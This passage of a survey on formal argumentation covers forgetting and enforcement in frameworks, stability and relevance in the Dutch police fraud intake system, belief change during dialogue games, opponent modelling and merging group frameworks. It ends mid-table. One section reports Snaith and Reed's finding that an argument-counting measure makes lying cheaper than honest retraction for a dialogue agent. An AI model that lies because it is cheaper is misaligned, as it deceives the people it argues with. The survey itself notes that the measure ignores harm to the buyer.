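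Baumann and colleagues list 25 properties one might want from forgetting and work out which of them imply others. The order in which an agent forgets several arguments can matter. In one case, forgetting x and then b gives the same stable extensions as forgetting b and then x, but the first order leaves two extra self-attacking arguments in the graph. An agent that forgets to save memory could therefore end up with a larger framework than necessary.

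When arguments come from rules, the agent must also decide what to forget. In *First Steps Towards Forgetting in ASPIC+*, Abderrazik and Doder (2025) distinguish the effects of forgetting on the language, on the arguments and their conclusions, and on whether those conclusions remain justified.

### Enforcement as a form of belief change

Enforcement also changes a framework to reach a required result, but it can change the agent's other views too. For example, adding one argument that attacks everything outside the chosen set leaves that set as the only extension, so every other position is lost. Haret, Wallner and Woltran's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* defines a form of enforcement that adds the chosen position while keeping as many of the old ones as possible.

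Their example is a prime minister who privately favours spending cuts during an economic downturn. If the public wants the government to borrow, she can propose "cuts or borrowing". But if the public's view is "no cuts", combining the two views gives "cuts or no cuts", which rules nothing out, so she has to rule out some possibility the public would allow. Depending on what she rules out, she could propose "cuts", "cuts or borrowing", or "no borrowing without cuts".

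Haret and colleagues proved that this operation is the mirror image of revision. If K is the current position and M is the one to enforce, the agent negates both, revises the negation of K by the negation of M, and negates the result:

enforce(K, M) = ¬(¬K revised by ¬M)

Revision selects some of the possibilities that the new information allows, whereas enforcement keeps all the possibilities that M allows and adds others. Every revision operator that satisfies the six postulates therefore yields an enforcement operator with matching properties, including one based on Dalal's distance.

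Haret and colleagues had to weaken some of these properties for argumentation frameworks, again because of realizability. Suppose {a, b} and {a, c} are admissible, {a, b, c} is not, and an agent wants to make {b, c} admissible as well. If all three two-argument sets are admissible, no two of the arguments can attack each other. The set {a, b, c} is then conflict-free and defends all its members, so it is admissible. The agent must either accept {a, b, c} or give up one of the old sets.

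## Can an agent tell whether later information will alter its conclusion?

An agent can tell whether later information will alter its conclusion if it has a list of everything it might still learn. It checks whether the conclusion holds under every combination of those items, and if it does, the agent can stop inquiring. Otherwise, a related test shows which open questions are worth settling. Both tests are computationally hard in the worst case, but on the Dutch police's rules for online fraud a program takes well under a second on average.

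### Incomplete frameworks

Suppose the driver knows that repairs and high winds sometimes close the bridge, but not whether either has closed it today. She can represent this with an *incomplete argumentation framework*, in which some arguments or attacks may turn out to be absent. Argument a (take the bridge) is certain, and two uncertain arguments attack it: r (repairs have closed the bridge) and w (high winds have closed the bridge).

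A *completion* is an ordinary framework that settles every uncertain element as present or absent. An attack can be present only if both its arguments are. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Comparative Expressivity for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, use a framework of the same shape as the driver's. It has four completions:

| Repairs (r) | Winds (w) | Accepted set |
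|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | {a} |
| present | absent | {r} |
| absent | present | {w} |
| present | present | {r, w} |

A reasoner *possibly* accepts an argument if it is accepted in at least one completion, and *necessarily* accepts it if it is accepted in all of them. The driver possibly but not necessarily accepts argument a. Both notions have credulous and sceptical versions. For example, an argument has necessary credulous acceptance if every completion has an extension that contains it.

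Each uncertain argument doubles the number of completions, so 10 uncertain arguments give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. Uncertain attacks also increase the number, but by less when the arguments they involve are uncertain too. For example, one uncertain argument with one uncertain attack on a certain argument gives three completions instead of four, because the attack disappears if the argument does. An agent with many uncertain arguments and attacks therefore cannot check the completions one by one.

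### When to stop, and what to ask

A conclusion has *stability* if its status is the same in every completion. (This is unrelated to stable semantics.) The idea came from work on structured argumentation, and *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) applied it to abstract frameworks. If the driver rings the council and hears that repairs have closed the bridge, only the two completions containing r remain. She rejects a in both, so she has no reason to ask about the wind. If the council tells her there are no repairs, she still has to ask about the wind.

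An agent can use *relevance* to identify the questions worth asking. Adding or removing an uncertain element is relevant to a status if, in some situation, it is the last step needed to make that status stable. The absence of repairs and the absence of high winds are both relevant to accepting a. Whether the café across the river is open is irrelevant, because no path of attacks leads from an argument about the café to a. An agent can discard such questions immediately under any semantics that satisfies directionality, such as grounded or preferred.

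Relevance does not rank the remaining questions, because it doesn't account for how likely each answer is or how hard it is to get. An agent could therefore spend an hour on a relevant question and get an answer that doesn't settle anything.

### Questions about a whole set

Sometimes an agent needs to know whether a particular set of arguments will be an extension, for example because a group must defend them as a joint position. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, extended relevance to this case and added the stricter notion of *strong relevance*, which applies to an addition or removal if the agent cannot reach the desired stable result without it.

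Suppose the driver also has argument n, "the council's website lists no road works today". She does not know whether the website is up to date, so n's attack on r is uncertain. She wants to know whether {a, n} will be admissible:

- The absence of w is strongly relevant. If high winds have closed the bridge, neither a nor n attacks w, and the set cannot defend a.
- The absence of r is relevant but not strongly relevant. The set needs it only if n fails to attack r.

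It therefore makes sense for her to ask about the wind first. If the wind has closed the bridge, she can drop the whole position without finding out how often the council updates its website.

Xiong and Zhang compared the cost of finding relevant elements for a set with earlier results for a single argument:

| Semantics | One argument, credulous | One argument, sceptical | A given set | A given set, strong relevance |
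|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete | in NP | fast |
| Complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | fast | fast |
| Stable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | fast | fast |
| Preferred | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete or coNP-complete |

(The last entry depends on whether the agent wants the set to be an extension or wants to rule it out.)

The problem is easier for a set of arguments than for a single argument because the agent already knows which arguments it has to defend. Under stable semantics, for example, it only needs to check the attacks within the set and the attacks from the set on outside arguments. With a single argument, the agent must also search for other arguments that could be accepted with it, and these may differ from one completion to the next.

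For a similar reason, strong relevance is easy to test. To test whether the absence of w is strongly relevant, the agent assumes that w is present and checks whether {a, n} can still be admissible in some completion. This kind of check is fast under every semantics in the table except preferred.

Xiong and Zhang left open the exact computational complexity of ordinary relevance under grounded semantics. It is difficult to determine because a grounded extension must be built from unattacked arguments. If x attacks y, and y may or may not attack x, then {x} is a complete extension in either case but is grounded only if y does not attack back. An attack that makes no difference under complete semantics can therefore be relevant under grounded semantics.

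### Fraud complaints at the Dutch police

The Dutch police receive about 40,000 complaints of online trade fraud a year (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*). Many come from people who paid a web shop or a second-hand seller and received nothing. Complaints submitted through the police's web form often lacked information, so analysts had to contact the complainant before they could decide whether the case was fraud (Odekerken, 2024, *Arguing with incomplete information*).

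The complainant describes what happened in ordinary Dutch, and the researchers' intake system extracts observations from the text. It then asks further questions until the answer to "Is this person a victim of fraud?" is stable. For example, if someone has waited three months for an order but has not mentioned paying for it, the system asks about payment. If the person did not pay, no further information could support a finding of fraud, so the system stops asking questions. If the person did pay, it goes on to ask about the web shop.

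Odekerken chose argumentation partly because an analyst can inspect the reasons for a conclusion, and partly because a program using grounded semantics can leave a question undecided. Both properties matter when a mistake has serious consequences for a complainant or a shop.

The underlying model is a restricted form of ASPIC+, which Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, describe in detail. Observations are certain, every rule admits exceptions, and arguments attack one another by reaching contradictory conclusions. The designers left out strict rules so that police staff with no training in argumentation could write and change the rules themselves. One of the paper's examples concerns whether a web shop is deceptive:

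- If its address resembles that of a popular shop, it is probably *typosquatting*, which means using a misspelling of the other shop's name.
- If it is typosquatting, it is probably deceptive.
- If its prices are unrealistically low, it is probably deceptive.
- If a trustmark company has registered it, it is probably not deceptive.

An analyst who knows only that the address resembles a popular one can accept that the shop is deceptive, but this conclusion is not stable. The shop might have a trustmark, which would support an equally strong argument against the conclusion and leave the matter undecided. The analyst might also learn that the address is the company's own name and not a misspelling. To make the conclusion stable, the analyst has to establish that the shop has no trustmark, and also that it is typosquatting or that its prices are unrealistically low, so these three findings are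 the relevant ones.

Working out the status of a claim is fast, even though the rules can generate exponentially many arguments, because the algorithm works with sets of rules instead of listing the arguments. Deciding stability is coNP-complete, since one possible future in which the claim's status differs is enough to refute stability. Deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Because of this difficulty, Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) used an approximate algorithm for stability in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*. Every conclusion the algorithm reports as stable is stable, but it can miss some stable conclusions. Its mistakes can therefore make an agent ask unnecessary questions, but never make it stop too early.

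The 2025 paper replaced it with an exact algorithm that uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem in logical rules and a general solver finds the solutions. To find every relevant question, the program works as follows:

1. It proposes a consistent set of answers that the user might give.
2. It checks whether these answers would make the claim stable. If not, it discards the set and all smaller sets inside it, because knowing less would not help.
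3. If the claim would be stable, the program removes each answer in turn. If the claim then stops being stable, that answer is relevant.
4. It discards all larger sets that contain this one, since they cannot reveal any more relevant answers, and repeats the process until no candidates remain.

Odekerken and colleagues tested both stability algorithms on the police's rule set, which has 43 rules and 60 possible statements, 30 of which the system can learn by asking. Both took about a tenth of a second on average. The approximate algorithm mislabelled 69 of 1,689 claims, or about 4%, while the exact one made no errors. The exact algorithm was also faster on artificial problems with 5,000 statements, averaging one second, compared with 82 seconds for the approximate one. An approximation was therefore unnecessary on these problems, despite the worst-case result.

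With the police's rules, deciding whether one answer was relevant took 0.17 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. Finding all the relevant answers took noticeably longer, especially when few answers were known, as at the start of an intake. Deciding relevance also quickly became harder as problems grew. With a ten-minute limit, the program solved every artificial problem with up to 90 statements, but only 16 of the 75 with 140 statements.

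In the police tests, which the paper calls "real-world", only the rules came from the police. The researchers sampled the known answers at random instead of taking them from complaints. The error rates therefore measure how well each algorithm detects stability under these rules, not how often the system recognises fraud.

### Why abstract completions can mislead

Odekerken and colleagues show that simplifying the police system by turning its possible arguments into an incomplete abstract framework, and testing that framework for stability, can give wrong answers.

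In one of their examples, a web shop claims to be long established, has a page on a review site and has few reviews. If it registered recently, it is suspect because it lied about its age. If it did not, it is suspect because an older shop with such a page should have more reviews. The conclusion that the shop is suspect is therefore stable, although neither argument for it is. A test that tracks only one argument will prolong the inquiry needlessly.

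An abstract framework can also lead an agent to ask a useless question. Suppose a traveller can go by train or by bicycle, and the two options are equally well supported. Snow would rule out the bicycle, but it would usually cancel the trains as well. The abstract framework treats "it will snow" and "it will snow, so the trains will be cancelled" as separate uncertain arguments. One completion therefore contains only the first argument, and there the traveller accepts the train. As a result, the framework marks snow as relevant, although no weather forecast could make the train acceptable.

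This second problem disappears if the framework includes a *dependency*, a condition such as "if the first argument is present, so is the second". Proietti and Yuste-Ginel studied how much such conditions add. They rank ways of representing uncertainty in ASPIC+ and abstract frameworks by the collections of completions that each can produce. From weakest to strongest, these are:

1. Uncertain abstract arguments.
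2. Uncertain premises.
3. Uncertain rules.
4. Uncertain abstract arguments with dependencies in which the presence of one or more arguments requires another.

Each can produce everything the previous ones can, and more. Suppose a visitor does not know whether today is a public holiday in a town where shops close on holidays. If the holiday is an uncertain premise, the visitor can either build both the argument that today is a holiday and the argument that the shops are closed, or build neither. Uncertain abstract arguments would also allow one without the other.

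Suppose the visitor is unsure which of three rules apply: that today is a holiday, that shops close on holidays, and that buses are free on holidays. There are five completions. One is empty, one contains only the holiday argument, two also contain the argument about either shops or buses, and one contains all three. Uncertain premises cannot produce exactly these five. The argument about shops would need an extra premise, such as "this town follows the usual closing law", and in ASPIC+ every premise is also an argument, so some completions would contain an argument that should not be there.

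Uncertain rules also cannot express some cases. Suppose x, y and z are uncertain arguments, and z must be present whenever x and y both are, but every other combination is possible. With rules, z would have to use one rule from x and another from y. It would then contain a smaller argument that would have to appear wherever z did, but z must be able to appear alone. Dependencies can express this case directly if they allow several arguments in the "if" part, a requirement that Proietti and Yuste-Ginel overlooked in an earlier paper and corrected here.

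The most expressive representation may not be the best one to build. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel's translation from rules includes a dependency for every set of uncertain arguments whose rules are enough to build another argument, so the number of dependencies can grow exponentially. A designer who already has the rules can avoid listing them all by recording the uncertainty in the rules. Dependencies also do not help with the suspect web shop, where the agent has to track the conclusion rather than any one argument for it.

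### Choosing a move that works in every completion

An agent can also act on a dispute while parts of it remain uncertain. In 2018 Yannis Dimopoulos, Jean-Guy Mailly and Pavlos Moraitis introduced *control argumentation frameworks*, which have a fixed part, an uncertain part and a part that the agent controls. The agent looks for a set of its own arguments to put forward that will make its target arguments accepted however the uncertain part turns out.

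Suppose a dealer wants a customer to accept the argument for buying a van. The customer may think that the van is too old for the city's low-emission zone, or that it will be expensive to run, or both, or neither. The dealer has two possible replies:

- The customer can park outside the zone. This answers only the objection about emissions.
- A garage has fitted an electric motor. This answers both objections.

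The reply about parking works in two of the four completions, while the reply about the motor works in all four, so the dealer can use the motor reply without finding out what the customer thinks. A control framework can also include a conflict whose direction is unknown, for example when the dealer does not know which of two arguments the customer finds stronger.

This robustness makes the search harder. For credulous acceptance under stable semantics, the agent needs a move such that, for every completion, some extension contains the target. These three nested choices place the problem in Σ₃ᵖ, two levels above NP. Sceptical acceptance under stable semantics is one level lower, because "for every completion" and "for every extension" combine into a single search for a counterexample. Grounded semantics is also one level lower, because the agent can quickly compute the only extension of each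 completion. If the agent needs only a move that works in at least one completion, credulous acceptance is in NP.

Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis applied the method to negotiation in 2019. A negotiating agent picks the offer it prefers, then searches its uncertain model of the opponent for arguments that would support that offer whichever completion is correct. Their experiments with software negotiators favoured this approach. But the guarantee holds only if the model allows for the actual opponent. If the customer's real objection is that the van is too tall for their garage, the reply about the motor will fail. Modelling an opponent in a persuasion dialogue raises the same difficulty.

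### What is not on the list

All these methods require someone to list the possible changes in advance, as Prakken's universal frameworks do, so "stable" means that nothing on the list can alter the conclusion. The police system's list includes new observations but not new rules, and Odekerken and colleagues leave adding rules to future work. This matters in fraud cases because, as Odekerken notes, the makers of fraudulent web shops adapt to the procedures for taking them offline. A new kind of deception may fall outside every rule, and the system could then conclude that no further question would help even though an analyst would still want to ask one.

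The system's list also includes only futures that add observations, never ones that contradict an observation already recorded. This suits an inquiry into something that has already happened, such as whether a customer paid, but not facts that can change later. If a shop has a trustmark today and loses it next month, the stability test would not show in advance that a conclusion based on the trustmark might change, because the test treats the trustmark as settled.

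## How do agents argue when their beliefs change during the dialogue?

In most formal models of dialogue, agents keep their private beliefs fixed while they argue, and only the record of what they have said changes. Other models let agents change their beliefs when the dialogue ends, after each line of argument, or after each statement. The order of the moves can then decide who wins, because an agent's reply to one objection may give its opponent the material for a new objection.

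### The parts of a dialogue game

A *dialogue game* has a *protocol*, a set of rules that determine which moves each participant may make at each point and when the dialogue ends. Participants can typically assert a statement, challenge it by asking for reasons, accept it or reject it. Each participant has a private knowledge base and a public *commitment store*, which lists what it has asserted.

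In *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, Parsons and Sklar (2005) describe a persuasion protocol. An agent may assert a statement only if it can build an acceptable argument for the statement from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. If the other agent challenges the statement, the speaker must assert the argument's premises one at a time.

Suppose Mira wants to persuade Sam that the library is shut. She believes that today is Monday and that the library shuts on Mondays, while Sam believes only that today is Monday. Mira asserts that the library is shut, and Sam challenges her. She asserts that today is Monday, and he accepts this. She then asserts that the library shuts on Mondays, and he challenges this rule. She can justify the rule only by repeating it. Sam has no argument against it, so he accepts the rule and then the conclusion. Mira's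 commitment store now contains three statements and Sam's is empty.

Parsons and Sklar note that private beliefs are usually assumed to stay fixed during a dialogue while commitment stores grow. Verdicts can still change as agents present new arguments. If Sam had countered with an equally strong argument that the library is open, Mira would no longer have had an acceptable argument for her claim.

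### Updating beliefs when the dialogue ends

Parsons and Sklar consider fixed beliefs reasonable during a dialogue, but afterwards an agent usually needs to remember what it has learned. They compare four ways to update its knowledge base:

| Update | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Add everything the other agent asserted | The agent may add claims it rejected |
| Add the premises of newly accepted arguments | The agent may leave out conclusions it drew from them |
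| Add the conclusions of newly accepted arguments | The agent keeps old beliefs that it no longer accepts |
| Replace each belief whose negation the agent now accepts | The agent learns nothing about subjects on which it had no belief |

They favour adding the conclusions. This also adds the premises, because each premise of an acceptable argument is itself the conclusion of an acceptable argument. Sam would add the rule about Mondays and the conclusion that the library is shut. Mira would add nothing because Sam made no assertions.

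Parsons and Sklar measure agreement by dividing the number of beliefs two agents share by the number that at least one of them holds. Mira and Sam's agreement rises from 1/2 to 2/3 during the dialogue. It stays below 1 because Mira never stored the conclusion she argued for.

Whether agreement grows depends on the protocol. In a *closed-mouth* dialogue, an agent may reject a statement without saying why, so the other agent never learns which objection to answer. In an *open-mouthed* dialogue, an agent that finds a statement unacceptable must challenge it or assert its negation before rejecting it. Parsons and Sklar proved that both agents then end with the same verdict on the subject. That verdict may be that neither side has an acceptable argument, which Parsons and Sklar call *deadlock*. This happens, for example, if two colleagues hold equally strong and contradictory beliefs about whether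 the printer works.

They also state that two agents who hold open-mouthed dialogues on one new subject after another, and never reach deadlock, will converge on the same beliefs. Their proof does not account for the drawback in the table. Suppose Ana has a vague belief that a shop is open, and Ben has read a sign saying that it is not. Ben asserts that the shop is not open. Ana accepts this because his belief is stronger, and adds it to her knowledge base without deleting her old belief. Ben never adopts that old belief, so their knowledge bases never become identical. To converge, the agents would also need a rule for deleting beliefs, which Parsons and Sklar leave to future work.

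### Updating beliefs after each line of argument

People often learn something in one part of an argument and use it in another. Okuno and Takahashi (2009), in *Argumentation System with Changes of an Agent's Knowledge Base*, illustrate this with a policeman questioning a murder suspect, who claims that he is innocent and that there is no evidence against him. The policeman has two objections:

- The police found the suspect's licence near the scene. The suspect replies that someone had stolen it.
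- Only the suspect was near the scene at the time. The suspect replies that he was at a place called facility A.

The suspect can answer both objections, so he wins if the policeman's beliefs stay fixed. But the policeman also knows that nobody can enter facility A without a licence. He cannot use this rule until he learns that the suspect had no licence.

Okuno and Takahashi's procedure works as follows:

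1. Build a tree of the arguments that the two agents can make, with the claim at the root.
2. Choose a line of argument that ends with an unanswered reply from the proposer (here, the suspect), and go through it.
3. Add what the proposer has established to the hearer's knowledge base, and delete any belief that contradicts a conclusion the hearer has accepted.
4. Rebuild the tree from the new knowledge base and repeat. The proposer wins if the hearer comes to believe the claim and no longer believes its negation. The proposer loses if there is no line left that it can win.

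The order in which they discuss the objections decides the result:

| Step | Licence first | Alibi first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policeman accepts that someone stole the licence | The policeman accepts the alibi and drops the belief that the suspect was near the scene |
| 2 | The policeman says that the suspect was near the scene, and the suspect gives his alibi | The policeman mentions the licence, and the suspect says that someone stole it |
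| 3 | The policeman replies that nobody can enter the facility without a licence | The policeman now knows enough to attack the alibi, but that line is closed |
| Winner | Policeman | Suspect |

A proposer who can win in every order would also win if beliefs stayed fixed, but the example shows that a proposer who would win with fixed beliefs may still lose in some orders. The proposer therefore has to consider the order of its replies as well as whether it has a reply to each objection. Okuno and Takahashi's implementation left the choice of line to the user.

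The procedure always ends. Once the agents have gone through a move, it never reappears in a later tree, because a belief the hearer has deleted never returns. Both knowledge bases are finite, so the moves eventually run out.

Only the hearer's beliefs change in this procedure, so the suspect could not use anything the policeman told him. *A Semantics for Dynamic Argumentation Frameworks* (Takahashi and Nambu, 2012) describes a later version in which both agents can build arguments from a shared commitment store. A critic can then lose by adding an objection. Suppose a planner proposes a picnic at a lake, and a friend objects that a free shuttle bus has made the lake crowded and that they have no car.

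If the friend starts with the crowds, the planner suggests going early. When the friend then mentions the car, the planner can suggest the shuttle bus and wins. If the friend starts with the car, the planner has not yet heard of the bus and cannot reply. A participant who cannot reply loses, so the dialogue ends there and the friend wins.

Takahashi and Nambu give each order its own extension. In this example, one extension contains the planner's proposal and both replies, and the other contains only the objection about the car. A single framework of everything that either person could say would hide this difference.

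### Retracting a statement or lying

An agent that cannot answer an objection normally has to retract its statement. Deleting the statement from its commitment store may not be enough, because the statement may still follow from its other commitments. The agent must then choose which of those commitments to give up too.

Snaith and Reed compare the options by their effects on the whole argumentation system instead of ranking beliefs in advance by importance. For each option, they count the arguments that the agent would lose, gain, stop accepting or start accepting. One of their examples has the structure of the following story. A seller claims that a house is quiet, because the road is a dead end and because the neighbours are retired. Both inferences rely on a surveyor's advice. The seller now has to retract the claim and has these options:

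- Give up the surveyor's advice. This takes one deletion, but the seller loses five arguments: the advice itself, an argument for each of the two inferences, and both arguments that the house is quiet. The advice also protected an unrelated belief from an objection, so the seller stops accepting that belief too. The cost is 6.
- Give up both the dead end and the retired neighbours. The seller loses these two premises, both arguments that the house is quiet, and an argument that children can play in the road. The cost is 5.
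- Give up both inferences. The seller loses six arguments, so the cost is 6. (Snaith and Reed's text gives this total as 4, but the effects they list add up to 6.)

The option that loses the fewest arguments therefore takes two deletions, although one would have been enough. The count includes arguments the seller has not yet used, because giving up a premise could prevent the seller from using them later in the dialogue.

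An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to lie. Suppose the buyer objects that the house will be noisy because it is next to a church with bells. The seller knows that the bells would not be a problem if they were under repair, but has no reason to think that they are. Claiming that they are would add one argument to the seller's system, which counts as a change of 1. By this measure, lying is better than any honest retraction.

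The measure leaves out the harm to the buyer and the chance that the seller gets caught. Snaith (2013), in *Argument revision and its role in dialogue*, points out that a liar must also work out what it has to appear to believe from then on. Parsons and Sklar consider a liar caught if it must assert both a statement and its negation in the same dialogue. They proved that the probability of getting caught approaches 1 over repeated open-mouthed dialogues, where agents must give reasons. The proof assumes that the risk does not fade over time. With a constant risk of 2% per dialogue, for example, the liar has about an 87% chance of getting caught within 100 dialogues.

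Snaith and Reed also discuss lying to protect a secret. In their example, a minister opposes spending on welfare because the government expects a war, but cannot say so. Instead, the minister says that education needs the money, although the education department is under budget. To make this claim look acceptable, the minister must argue as if the department's surplus did not exist.

### Modelling the other side

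An agent can choose its arguments better if it knows what the other agent believes, but it usually has to guess. An *opponent model* is often a list of belief sets that the other agent might hold. In the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016), one contribution attaches a probability to each set and treats persuasion as a planning problem. Suppose three sets have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A plan that works against the first two sets has an 80% chance of success, so the agent should choose it over a plan that works against the first and third, which has a 70% chance.

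*Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) studies how a persuader should update such a list without using probabilities. After each assertion, a *basic* persuader adds the asserted statement to every set. A *smart* persuader does the same, but if the responder is still unconvinced, it also deletes every set under which the responder should have been convinced. Both kinds of persuader give up when their model implies that nothing they could say would convince the responder.

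If the responder's actual beliefs are on the list at the start, they stay on it, so neither persuader gives up while success is still possible. If they are not, a smart persuader may give up just before it would have succeeded. Suppose Maya will go to a concert if she knows that it is free, that the weather will be dry and that the last bus leaves late. A friend assumes she already knows that it is free and knows about either the weather or the bus, but she knows only about the weather.

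1. The friend says that the weather will be dry, and Maya is not convinced. If she had known about the bus, she would now know all three facts, so the friend deletes that possibility.
2. The friend says that the last bus leaves late. According to the remaining possibility, Maya now knows all three facts, but she is still not convinced.
3. The friend deletes this possibility too. The list is now empty, so the friend gives up without mentioning that the concert is free.

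In Black and Hunter's version, the persuader has five beliefs, and asserting the wrong one can prevent it from succeeding. If we go through all 120 orders in which it could assert them, a persuader that continues until it runs out of beliefs succeeds in 40. A smart persuader succeeds in only 22 of these, because its mistaken model makes it give up too soon in the other 18. If the list included the responder's actual beliefs, the smart persuader would succeed in all 40.

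Black and Hunter assume that the responder is honest, trusts the persuader and learns nothing from anyone else during the dialogue. The last assumption can fail in a changing environment, so a persuader's correct model of the responder can become wrong. If Maya saw a forecast of rain during the conversation, her beliefs might no longer match anything on her friend's list.

Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, found that more expressive opponent models improved an agent's performance in dialogues. An agent can also use its experience of earlier dialogues to extend its opponent model. In the method that Hadjinikolis and colleagues (2013) present in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, the agent adds arguments to the model if they are likely to be related to those the opponent already knows. Calculating these likelihoods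 exactly takes exponential time, so the method estimates them by random sampling.

### Asserting and listening

*Reasoning Alignment for Agentic AI* (Rienstra, van der Torre and Yu, 2025) treats asserting and listening as linked operations. To assert something, an agent builds arguments from its knowledge base, evaluates them and states an accepted conclusion. When it listens, it revises its knowledge base with what it has heard, then uses the revised version to work out what to assert next.

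They represent each operation with a *reasoning alignment diagram*, which shows two routes from the same input to the same output. One route defines the correct result, and the other reaches it through arguments that can serve as an explanation. For listening, they use *full-meet revision*. Suppose a driver believes that the bridge is open, the ferry is running and the tunnel is shut, and then hears that the bridge and the ferry never operate at the same time.

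With the direct method, she finds the largest sets of old beliefs that are consistent with the news. One set contains the beliefs about the bridge and the tunnel, and the other contains those about the ferry and the tunnel. She keeps only the belief about the tunnel, because it is in both sets, and adds the news.

On the other route, she builds arguments from her old beliefs and the news, but ignores any attack by an argument that uses only old beliefs. This gives two stable extensions, which correspond to the same two sets with the news added. They share the news and the belief about the tunnel, so the result is the same. The attacks also show why she gave up her belief about the bridge. If the ferry is running, the news implies that the bridge is closed.

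Rienstra and colleagues proved that the two routes agree whenever an agent uses full-meet revision on a finite, consistent set of beliefs. This form of revision is very cautious, since the driver gives up both the bridge and the ferry although giving up one would be enough. Like the AGM postulates, it requires her to accept whatever she hears, so if two speakers contradict each other, she believes the one who spoke last. Rienstra and colleagues mention that a listener could instead ignore a statement, question it or challenge it. They leave combining listening and asserting into a full dialogue to future work, and prove nothing about whether such a dialogue ends or treats its participants fairly.

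### Whether the dialogue ends, and whether the result is fair

To prevent endless dialogues, Parsons and Sklar forbid agents from making the same move twice, except to restate a claim as its own justification. This rule can block relevant information if the world changes during the dialogue. Suppose two drivers are discussing their route while a bridge opens, closes and opens again. A driver who said that the bridge was open the first time could not say so again, although it is true again and matters to their decision.

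They could avoid this by dating their statements, as Pollock proposed for observations. But every new report would then allow a new statement, so the rule would no longer guarantee that the dialogue ends. Okuno and Takahashi's guarantee has the same limit, because it depends on finite knowledge bases that receive nothing from outside the dialogue. Agents that keep observing need another way to end the dialogue, such as a deadline.

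*Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) defines two standards for the result of a dispute in which participants can add or withdraw information. A protocol is *sound* if the proposer wins only when what the participants have said justifies the proposer's initial argument. It is *fair* if a participant can still win when what the participants have said supports that participant's side, as long as nobody adds new information. Prakken showed that some protocols that work well with fixed information do not meet these standards when the information changes. He also defined a protocol that meets both when the information changes.

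Suppose that in the murder case the policeman had mentioned the facility's entry rule at the start, and he and the suspect had then discussed the alibi before anything else. When the suspect later says that someone stole his licence, he supplies the premise that was missing from the argument against his alibi. A protocol that never reopens a finished line of argument would still let him win, so it would be neither sound nor fair. Prakken (2005) proposed dialogue games in which each move attacks or surrenders to an earlier move by the other participant. If the rules allow replies to moves other than the latest one, the policeman can return to the alibi.

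Both standards depend only on what the participants have said, so the friend who objects to the picnic can win by mentioning the car and keeping quiet about the shuttle bus. This result is sound, because nobody has answered the objection, but the planner gives up a trip they could have made.

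## Can a group's agreement last when members keep adding arguments?

A group's agreement can last when members add arguments, as long as no new argument attacks what they have accepted. It is less likely to last when the group itself changes. When someone joins or leaves, the accepted arguments may change even though nobody has learned anything about the world. Members can even lose an agreement by sharing what they know.

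### Merging several frameworks

Suppose two friends are talking about a lake, and three arguments are relevant:

- t: the water passed a test this week.
- p: the lake is polluted.
- s: go for a swim.

Priya knows t and p, which she thinks attack each other, but has not considered s, the argument for swimming. Quentin thinks that p attacks s, and has not heard about the test, so he does not know t. If they vote on which arguments they accept, s cannot win, because Quentin rejects it and Priya has never considered it. But combining their graphs gives t ⇄ p → s, whose preferred extensions are {t, s} and {p}, so s is credulously accepted even though neither friend accepted it alone.

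Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, use an example of this kind to argue that a group should merge its members' graphs instead of voting on their verdicts. Pooling every attack is not good enough either. If one member in a thousand thinks that x attacks y, and the other 999 have considered both arguments and disagree, the pooled graph still contains the attack. Their own method has three steps:

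1. Each agent extends its framework to cover every argument that anyone in the group has raised.
2. The group finds the frameworks that are closest to all the extended ones, taken together.
3. It evaluates these frameworks and combines the results, for example by accepting a set that lies inside some extension of each.

In the first step, an agent must distinguish an attack it has rejected from one it has never considered. If it already knew both arguments and recorded no attack between them, it keeps that judgement. If one of the arguments is new to it, it adopts the attack when every agent that knows both arguments agrees that the attack exists. When those agents disagree, it records the attack in an *ignorance relation*. The result is an incomplete framework in which all the arguments are certain but some attacks may be uncertain.

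If nobody knows both arguments, the agent assumes that neither attacks the other. This default is risky when members keep bringing new information. Suppose one member proposes a picnic on the lawn and another mentions that the gardener is spraying weedkiller today. If neither has heard the other's argument, the merged framework treats the two as compatible.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues measure the distance between two frameworks by counting 1 for each attack that is present in one and absent from the other, and ½ for each attack that is unknown in only one of them. A group that minimises the sum of these distances follows the majority, while a group that minimises the largest distance protects its most isolated member. In one of their examples with four agents, two frameworks tie with a total distance of 6.5. The first is at most 2 away from any agent, but the second is 3 away from one of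 them, so minimising the largest distance rules out the second.

Merging can also end an agreement. In the bridge dispute, suppose the driver knows a (take the bridge), b (the bridge is reported closed) and c (the drone saw traffic on it). She accepts a because c defeats b. Her passenger knows a, c and d (the drone's camera is faulty) but not b, so he accepts a too. In the merged graph, d → c → b → a, d defeats c, so b stands and defeats a. Coste-Marquis and colleagues observe that agents may all accept an argument only because each lacks information about the attacks on it.

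### Voting when someone joins or leaves

When all the agents know the same arguments, minimising the sum of distances amounts to a majority vote on each attack, and a tie leaves the attack uncertain. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) describes a majority rule that instead includes an attack if at least half the agents support it.

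Suppose three villagers are planning a summer fair. Argument m is that they should hold it on the meadow, and argument f is that the meadow flooded in March. All three know about the flood, but they disagree about whether it is a reason against using the meadow in June. Two think that f attacks m, and one does not.

| Group | Votes for and against the attack | Accepted if a tie leaves the attack uncertain | Accepted if a tie counts as an attack |
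|---|---|---|---|
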